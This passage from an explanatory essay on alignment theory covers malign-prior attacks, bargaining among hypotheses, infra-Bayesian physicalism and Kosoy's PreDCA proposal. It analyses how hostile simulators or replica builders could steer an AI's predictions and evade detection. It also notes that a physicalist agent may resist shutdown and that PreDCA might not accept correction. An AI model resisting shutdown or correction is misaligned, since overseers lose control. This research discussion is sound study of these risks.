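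| Weighted bargaining | Any action, with a 10 percent chance | The person's best, 10 percent of the time |

Suppose the person gives their favourite action 0.95 and a second action 0.60, while the attacker gives the second action 1 and everything else 0. The favourite's lowest score is then 0 and the second action's is 0.60, so the lowest-score rule makes the AI take the second action, even though the person prefers the first. The floor guarantees only that the person finds the result tolerable.

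Averaging would also reject this attack, because the person's favourite action averages 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and the other action averages only 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 = 0.64. But the attacker would succeed against averaging with an action that the person scores at 0.85, because its average is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 = 0.865.

The attacker's influence depends heavily on how the person scores actions. If they score every action between 0.45 and 0.55, the attacker can get any action chosen. If they give 1 to every acceptable action and 0 to the rest, an attacker with less than half the weight can only choose among acceptable actions, but the person can't express preferences among those.

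For bargaining, a standard method is the weighted Nash solution, which maximises

(h − h₀)^0.9 × (c − c₀)^0.1,

where h and c are the scores that the person and the attacker give to an option, and h₀ and c₀ are what they would get if they failed to agree. Suppose h₀ and c₀ are both 0, the attacker's favourite action is one the person scores at 0, and the attacker gives 0 to everything else. An action can be a program that makes a random choice, so one option is to take the attacker's favourite with probability q and the person's best otherwise. The formula is then proportional to (1 − q)^0.9 × q^0.1, which is largest at q = 0.1. Bargaining therefore gives a possible catastrophe a 10 percent chance, while averaging gives it none. If the attacker only wants resources, it might accept about a tenth of them instead, which would be much less bad.

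Threats can increase the attacker's share. If the person would still get half of their best possible score without an agreement, q is 0.05. An attacker that can reduce this fallback to 0 doubles q to 0.1.

Leake and Persson suggest countering threats with Rose bargaining, a rule from the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor asks readers to treat the problem of threats as an open question. Rose bargaining can also give several solutions to the same problem, and the participants would then have to bargain over which one to use.

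Leake and Persson don't specify how the hypotheses' weights should affect the bargaining. If every scoring function counted as an equal participant, q in the example would be one half, and an attacker that supplied 99 slightly different scoring functions could raise q to 0.99.

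## Treating the agent as part of the physical world

Kosoy and Wyeth trace the problem of hostile programs to the same omission. A universal prior does not reflect the fact that its user is a machine inside the world it predicts.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth compares the result to an argument that dualists, who believe that minds are separate from matter, should believe in God. A dualist finds it surprising to be a thinking being instead of a rock. A creator who is also a thinking being and takes an interest in others of its kind would explain this. Similarly, attackers who simulate only decision makers would explain why a predictor is running inside a robot.

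According to Kosoy, the omission means that the true hypothesis needs a long bridge rule, while attackers can write their output somewhere easy to describe, such as their universe's equivalent of electron spins. She told Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that this might save the attackers a hundred bits.

Describing the world from the predictor's viewpoint also makes some absurd hypotheses short. Suppose somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera. The hypothesis "ordinary physics until every pixel goes black, then a different fine-structure constant" is only slightly longer than ordinary physics, because "every pixel is black" is a simple condition on the AI's data. As a law of nature, the hypothesis is extremely contrived because it has to single out one camera in the universe. The same effect shortens a counterfeit of the form "ordinary physics until the question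 changes, then the attacker's answer".

### Beliefs about physics and computations

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, describes the world without reference to any observer. A hypothesis is a joint belief about two things:

- the physical state of the universe, or its whole history, in whatever terms the hypothesis uses;
- the outputs of programs.

Kosoy calls an assignment of an output to every program a computational universe. In one of them the 10^100th digit of pi is 3, and in another it is 7. Only one of these is mathematically possible, but an agent that hasn't done the calculation doesn't know which. The two parts of a hypothesis are usually connected. If a computer is about to print that digit, what appears on the paper depends on which computational universe is real.

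The "infra-Bayesian" part of the name means that the agent's belief is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected value over the set. For example, if all it knows about a coin is that the chance of heads is between 30 and 80 percent, it values a bet that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails at 3, so it prefers a guaranteed 4.

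Sets are useful because an agent is smaller than the world that contains it and can't hold a complete model of that world. Kosoy's example is a sequence whose even-numbered bits follow a rule while the odd-numbered bits do something the agent has no hypothesis for. An ordinary Bayesian who assumes the odd bits are fair coin flips can fail to learn the rule for the even bits. An infra-Bayesian can have a hypothesis that specifies the rule and leaves the odd bits unconstrained.

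### Which computations a world runs

The central mathematical tool is the bridge transform, which takes a hypothesis about the world and determines which programs that world runs. The idea is to check whether the physical world would look different if a program's output were different.

Imagine a world that consists of one lamp, along with a single program that outputs 0 or 1.

| Hypothesis | Lamp is on if the output is 1 | Lamp is on if the output is 0 | Chance that the world runs the program |
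| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lamp displays the output | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| A coin flip controls the lamp | 50% | 50% | 0% or more |
| The lamp has a faulty wire | 90% | 30% | 60% or more |

The last column comes from

P(the world runs the program) ≥ ½ × Σ |p₁(x) − p₀(x)|,

where x ranges over the lamp's states and p₁ and p₀ are their probabilities when the output is 1 and 0. For the faulty wire this is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. We can also split that hypothesis into two cases. With 60 percent probability the lamp displays the output, and otherwise it ignores the output and is on three times out of four. This gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 90 percent when the output is 1, and 0.4 × 0.75 = 30 percent when it is 0.

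In general, the transform assigns each physical state a set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. The assignment is legitimate if no rewriting of the outputs that the set allows contradicts the original hypothesis. In the first row of the table, suppose the lamp is on and the set contains both outputs. Rewriting the output from 1 to 0 gives a lit lamp with output 0, which the hypothesis forbids, so the set can contain only output 1. The state of the lamp determines the program's output, which is what it means for the world to run the program.

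This only works if the agent leaves the output open. If it already knows that 2 + 2 = 4, there is no alternative output to compare with, and the transform counts every world as running the calculation. Kosoy says a single probability distribution has roughly this effect for all programs, which is why the theory needs sets.

### How an agent finds itself

An agent's code is also a program, whose input is everything it has observed and done so far and whose output is its next action. Let G be the code of a robot that might wake up in a red room or a green one, and then lifts its left or right arm. One hypothesis describes a world with the robot in a red room:

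| G's choice on seeing red | G's choice on seeing green | What happens in this world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| left | left | left arm goes up |
| left | right | left arm goes up |
| right | left | right arm goes up |
| right | right | right arm goes up |

The world depends on the first column but not the second. It therefore runs G with the input "red room", and the hypothesis predicts that the robot will see red. A world in which nothing depends on G doesn't contain the robot, so the robot can ignore such a world when choosing what to do.

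No hypothesis here includes a bridge rule, which is a rule for turning physics into observations. The agent needs only the transform and its own code. It can obtain its code by quining, a standard trick for writing programs that reproduce their own text. The transform is the same for every hypothesis, so its length cancels when we compare them. This addresses the objection that the theory only hides the bridge rule in the transform, which somebody still has to write down.

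An attacker can't influence the agent by starting a copy at the decisive moment with invented memories, because the agent takes responsibility for an action only if the world has run its code on the whole history leading up to that action. How the theory treats copies also affects attackers. What matters is whether a world runs the agent on a given history, not how many copies it runs. Kosoy argues that the number of copies isn't well defined, because nobody can say whether two servers side by side, or one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors, would be one copy or two.

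### How much of the counterfeit's lead remains

In the running example's worst case, the intended hypothesis took 600 bits and the counterfeit 260. Without a location or bridge rule, the intended hypothesis takes only the 300 bits for physics. The counterfeit no longer needs its 40-bit output channel, so it takes 220, and its lead falls from 340 bits to 80.

The attacker can recover part of this. Under the universal prior, a universe divides its weight among the data streams a program could read from it. If we treat the agent as part of the physical world, the universe's full weight counts for every agent it runs, so an attacker who simulates a trillion candidate targets makes our AI a trillion times as likely to be among them. That adds about 40 bits to the lead, bringing it back to 120.

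The attacker's remaining lead in this example comes from the assumption that its physics takes 100 bits and ours takes 300. Physicalism can't do anything about a hostile universe that has a shorter description than ours. Kosoy and Appel claim only that hostile hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the truth, so "consensus" algorithms could deal with the rest. By the earlier estimate, one patient person answering questions can make up for about 20 bits. The claim therefore requires the attacker's total to be within roughly 20 bits of ours, and nobody knows whether it is.

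An ordinary universal prior includes every computable way of predicting, so an agent using one might in principle arrive at physicalism without having it built in. But a program that makes physicalist predictions has to contain the agent's own code, and Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so it has no finite code. Kosoy told Filan that an agent with access to a computer might find a short version of its code there and reach physicalism that way. This would reduce some of the problems, though she still expects building physicalism in from the start to have advantages.

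### Whether reading computations off physics is expensive

A debate from late 2025 concerns the step that the bridge transform performs. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* reconstructs an argument by the blogger cube_flipper that Solomonoff induction favours theories in which consciousness is a specific physical process, such as activity in the brain's electromagnetic field. According to the argument, a rule that picks out a pattern in a field is fairly short, while one that picks out a computation needs the many layers of interpretation described earlier and fits our experience no better.

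In this debate, "physicalist" refers to the theory about fields and "computationalist" to its rival. Kosoy's theory is computationalist in this sense, despite its original name, and she has since renamed it formal computational realism.

The essay's author finds the conclusion hard to accept and suspects that there is a simple theory of implementation, which would say when a physical system carries out a given computation. But no such theory is established, and a simple definition might be uncomputable, which would make it infinitely long by Solomonoff's standard. One commenter replied that field theories are more complex than they appear, because a field theory would need a new rule each time somebody moved a mind to a different material, while a computational theory would only have to connect the new implementation. Another argued that if experience follows necessarily from physical law,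 the program shouldn't have to specify a bridge.

The bridge transform is a candidate for the missing theory of implementation. Its definition takes a few lines and doesn't get longer as layers are added, because a program running on top of five others can affect the world as much as one wired directly into a circuit. In the finite setting that Kosoy and Appel worked out, the transform is also computable in principle. If the transform is right, the argument about layers doesn't apply to a physicalist prior. But an error in how it determines which computations a world runs would affect every hypothesis.

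### How PreDCA finds the user

Once an AI can tell which programs a world runs, it can look for people among them without a blob or a brain scan. Kosoy's proposal for doing this is PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance").

**Detection.** In each hypothesis, the AI looks for its precursors, the agents who could have prevented it from existing. Formally, an agent is a precursor if it could have followed some policy under which the AI's code would never have run.

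The AI classifies the precursors using measures of their intelligence and computing resources, what people know about other AIs, and perhaps a rough model of the human brain. It discards any hypothesis containing a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, because such a hypothesis probably describes a hostile simulation.

**Assistance.** The AI works out what the human precursors want and pursues some combination of their goals. It can also choose actions by a weighted vote among the surviving hypotheses.

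| Candidate | Is it a precursor? | What should happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person who starts the AI | Yes | The AI assists them |
| That person's cat | Yes, it could have gnawed through the power cable | The AI ignores it |
| Distant aliens | Yes, if they could have invaded long ago | The AI ignores them |
| A simulator | Yes, it could have left the simulation off | The AI discards the hypothesis |
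| Something the AI builds | No, it exists only if the AI builds it | It has no influence on the goal |
| The person after the AI has altered them | No | The earlier version counts |

The last two rows deal with the most worrying latecomer, an AI that fills the future with people who are easy to satisfy.

To infer what somebody wants, the AI asks which goal would make their behaviour look impressive without taking many bits to state. It gives a possible goal U the score

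−log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well by U) − K(U),

where K(U) is the description length of the goal. The first term is Kosoy's measure of intelligence. Take a chess player whose program is 60,000 bits long, with random policies drawn so that simple ones are more likely. (These figures are invented.) Suppose a random policy wins as often as this player with probability 2^−50,000, and the goal of winning takes 1,000 bits to state. Winning then scores 49,000. The goal "play exactly as this player does" fits the behaviour perfectly, but it takes about 60,000 bits to state, and a random policy matches the player with a probability of about 2^−60,000, so it scores roughly zero.

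One commenter pointed out that if the baseline treats all sequences of actions as equally likely, the formula might identify a person's goal as acting exactly like a copy of their own brain. If listing the chess player's moves took a million bits, the copying goal would score about 940,000 and could outscore the goal of winning. Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that favours simple policies, which removes this problem. People also pursue their goals imperfectly, which leaves the goals somewhat ambiguous. Kosoy thinks the AI could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or by a cautious rule.

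Since the human precursors might include everyone who ever lived, Kosoy added a way to single out the user. The AI measures how long it would take for its actions to affect an agent and for the agent's actions to affect it in return. Someone at the keyboard completes this loop in seconds. A neighbour who hears about the AI might take a day, and aliens four light years away would need at least eight years. In a later version, anyone whose loop is shorter than a fixed threshold counts as a user, and the AI discards hypotheses that contain no user or more than one.

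The definition of a precursor has a gap that attackers might exploit. If a hypothesis makes it certain that a simulator runs the AI, then supposing that the simulator decides not to run it contradicts the hypothesis, so the test gives no usable answer and the simulator escapes detection. Kosoy suggests also testing vaguer versions of each hypothesis, which leave the decision open. She also hopes that hypotheses that fix such a decision would be long enough to have little weight.

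### Objections and Kosoy's replies

A critique of PreDCA argues that the bridge transform doesn't detect which programs a world runs. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a mathematical theory, and another searches for a structure that would prove the theory consistent. They can't both succeed, so a world that runs only the first may contain information about the second. The transform treats that information as a sign that the second is running too.

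The critic then imagined a program that simulates a person, gives them an electric shock if a computer finds a contradiction, and reports only whether they screamed. A plain search for the contradiction produces the same single bit. Kosoy answered that a world running the plain search doesn't also contain the person, because a real or simulated person produces many other outputs that the search doesn't determine. By this standard, an attacker can't make the AI recognize a person just by producing that person's final answer.

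The critic's main worry was that PreDCA still has to filter attackers out of an enormous collection of hypotheses, and that no filter would catch them all. A simulator might secretly alter the physics of its simulation so that its own loop with the AI was tighter than the user's. Kosoy replied that a simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can see, including its exchanges with the user, or the evidence will refute it. The simulator therefore can't make the user's loop noticeably slower. The critic pointed out that the simulator could still add microscopic delays, but these would leave the user within the threshold.

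Kosoy was more concerned about a simulation that models the user so crudely that it contains no agent to detect. She suggested that the definition might have to include "coarse-grained" agents, or that any model good enough to fool the AI might turn out to be an agent with similar goals. She expects to need more mathematics to settle this.

Kosoy compared PreDCA to cryptography, where some protocols resist every attack within a defined model, even though the number of possible attacks is vast. A typical proof specifies what the attacker can do and what counts as success, then shows that any successful attack would also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard, so it covers attacks nobody has thought of. Kosoy hopes to turn her informal arguments into a similar theorem. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that defence is impossible because attacks are so varied, but PreDCA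 doesn't yet have definitions precise enough to prove such a theorem.

Under the theorem she has in mind, physicalist agents who share a universe, can see what the other sees and start from compatible priors would come to hold compatible beliefs. In conversation with Filan, she described the hostile prior as a failure of agreement. The AI sees nearly the same evidence as its user but concludes that it is in a simulation, because it gives its own viewpoint a special status. If the conjecture holds, the user should also believe any simulation hypothesis that the AI believes, and the user in that hypothesis would still be the right person. The AI might then not need a classifier. However, the theorem may also require the AI and the user to have similar goals, which PreDCA is supposed to bring about.

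### Physical replicas of Earth

These exchanges are about simulators. A replica builder uses real planets and real people, so whether PreDCA stops it depends on the definitions.

Suppose first that the attacker's universe has no original Earth, as in Wei Dai's scenario, quoted in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. If the builder had decided against making replicas, the AI would never have run. The builder is therefore a precursor, just as a simulator is. Detection depends on who could have prevented the AI from running, not on what its surroundings are made of.

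The classifier must then ignore distant aliens who could have invaded Earth but flag aliens who built it, which is difficult because both pass the same test for being precursors. The builder also may not be alien. Dai's argument requires that civilisations like ours fairly often make replicas, so the builder could be descended from people very like us or be an AI they created, and the rule for discarding hypotheses exempts both kinds of builder.

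Now suppose the replicas share a universe with the original Earth. If the builder had not made them, the AI's code would still have run on the original, so by the definition the builder is not a precursor and the hypothesis is not ruled out. This may be less harmful than it sounds, because the person on the replica runs the same program as the person on the original, so the AI finds one user with one set of goals. Nanobots that change what the person writes don't change that program, and PreDCA infers goals from the program rather than from a written answer.

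Nanobots could also alter the person's brain before the AI starts, which would create a second program. If either person then refused to build the AI, it would still run on the other planet. Under a strict reading of the definition, neither person is a precursor, so the AI would find no user and discard the hypothesis. If our own universe contained such a replica, the AI would discard the true hypothesis.

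Physicalism removes the advantage an attacker gets from making many replicas. A trillion replicas gave Dai's attacker about 40 bits, but under physicalism, copies that see the same things count only once. A universe with replicas would then have about the same weight as one without them, if both have the same laws and equally simple initial conditions. That is a big improvement, but equal weight is still far short of the 20-bit lead that a pointer needs if the classifier misses the builder.

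### A preference for more computation

Because of the "or more" in the lamp table, the bridge transform can establish that a world runs a program but never that it doesn't. A finer description of the same world might reveal further computations. Under the coin flip, the lamp's behavior shows no sign of the program, but the program could be running in the lamp's atoms. Even a complete theory of quantum fields might leave out some smaller structure that runs other programs.

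Since the agent plans for the worst case, it gains nothing by trying to prevent a computation. Suppose the agent loses 10 points whenever a computation that contains suffering runs, and loses 1 point if it switches off the machine running it. If the agent does nothing, the worst case is a loss of 10. If it switches the machine off, the worst case is that the computation is running somewhere else, for a total loss of 11, so the agent leaves the machine on.

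Kosoy and Appel call the resulting rule the monotonicity principle: running more programs can never make things worse. For an agent that cares only about seeing a red room or a green room, the losses L must satisfy

L(neither) ≥ L(red) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(green) ≥ L(both).

For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. Extra copies of itself never make an outcome worse for it. For an agent with wider concerns, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it values.

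Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, so a faithful pointer to a person's values would often violate the principle. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not be true physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, or that people who prefer death to suffering may be giving some weight to an afterlife. They also consider accepting the strange consequences.

In their view, the practical damage might be limited, since an AI that must choose between extinction and something worse has probably already failed. One exception is a compromise among several users. The AI might give each user a separate world, and Alice's world could contain copies of Bob whom she mistreats. The AI would count those copies as no worse than nothing, but Bob would disagree.

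Kosoy later sketched a modified theory without the principle, and in 2025 Marcus Ogren published a non-monotonic version. In Kosoy's modification, a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. The probability that the coin-flip lamp runs the program is then exactly zero, and for the faulty lamp it is exactly 60 percent. An agent can now want a computation to stop and expect to succeed. But Kosoy notes that an agent still can't confidently learn from evidence that a program isn't running. An AI's confidence that no hidden attacker is at work would therefore have to come from its prior.

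Kosoy also considers the case where humans are Cartesian, her term for agents who treat their own viewpoint as special. She proposes an AI that treats its user's viewpoint as special but not its own. The monotonicity principle would then no longer apply to goals defined by the user's experiences. The bridge rule would also return, this time for the user, and simulation hypotheses could regain their advantage. Kosoy doesn't regard this as a failure of alignment because the user would find the same hypotheses compelling. The designers of a value pointer may be less comfortable with it, since they would have to assume that their user ought to accept a simulator's influence.

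### What is still missing

Kosoy and Appel's first account assumes a finite number of programs, physical states and time steps. It contains no theorem about how quickly a physicalist agent learns. Kosoy told Filan she expects it to be provable, in a simple case, that if some harmless experiment reveals which universe the agent is in, the agent will do about as well as if it had known from the start. A year after publication, she reported little progress on the theory's open problems, but she had found no new ones.

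The physical world is also quantum mechanical, and the original theory isn't. Kosoy has sketched an extension in which every measurable quantity has a definite value with the usual probabilities, but the correlations between different quantities are left unspecified. When she described it, she had worked out the details only for simple special cases.

Beyond its underlying theory, PreDCA needs a classifier, which Kosoy listed among its main weaknesses. She said she had no concrete plan for building one because it depends on knowledge from outside computer science. She has since said she no longer thinks a model of human cognition is necessary, and that the remaining filter would be simpler. Another weakness is that an AI confident it had found its user would defer to people only as far as the inferred goals required, so it might not accept correction if it had identified the wrong user.

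Nobody has turned any of this into a working algorithm. How much computation a physicalist agent needs depends on its prior, as it does for ordinary agents. Even a bounded version of the universal prior would require an extremely large amount of computation. Efficient methods may exist for small, simple classes of worlds, but such a class may leave out the user's world.
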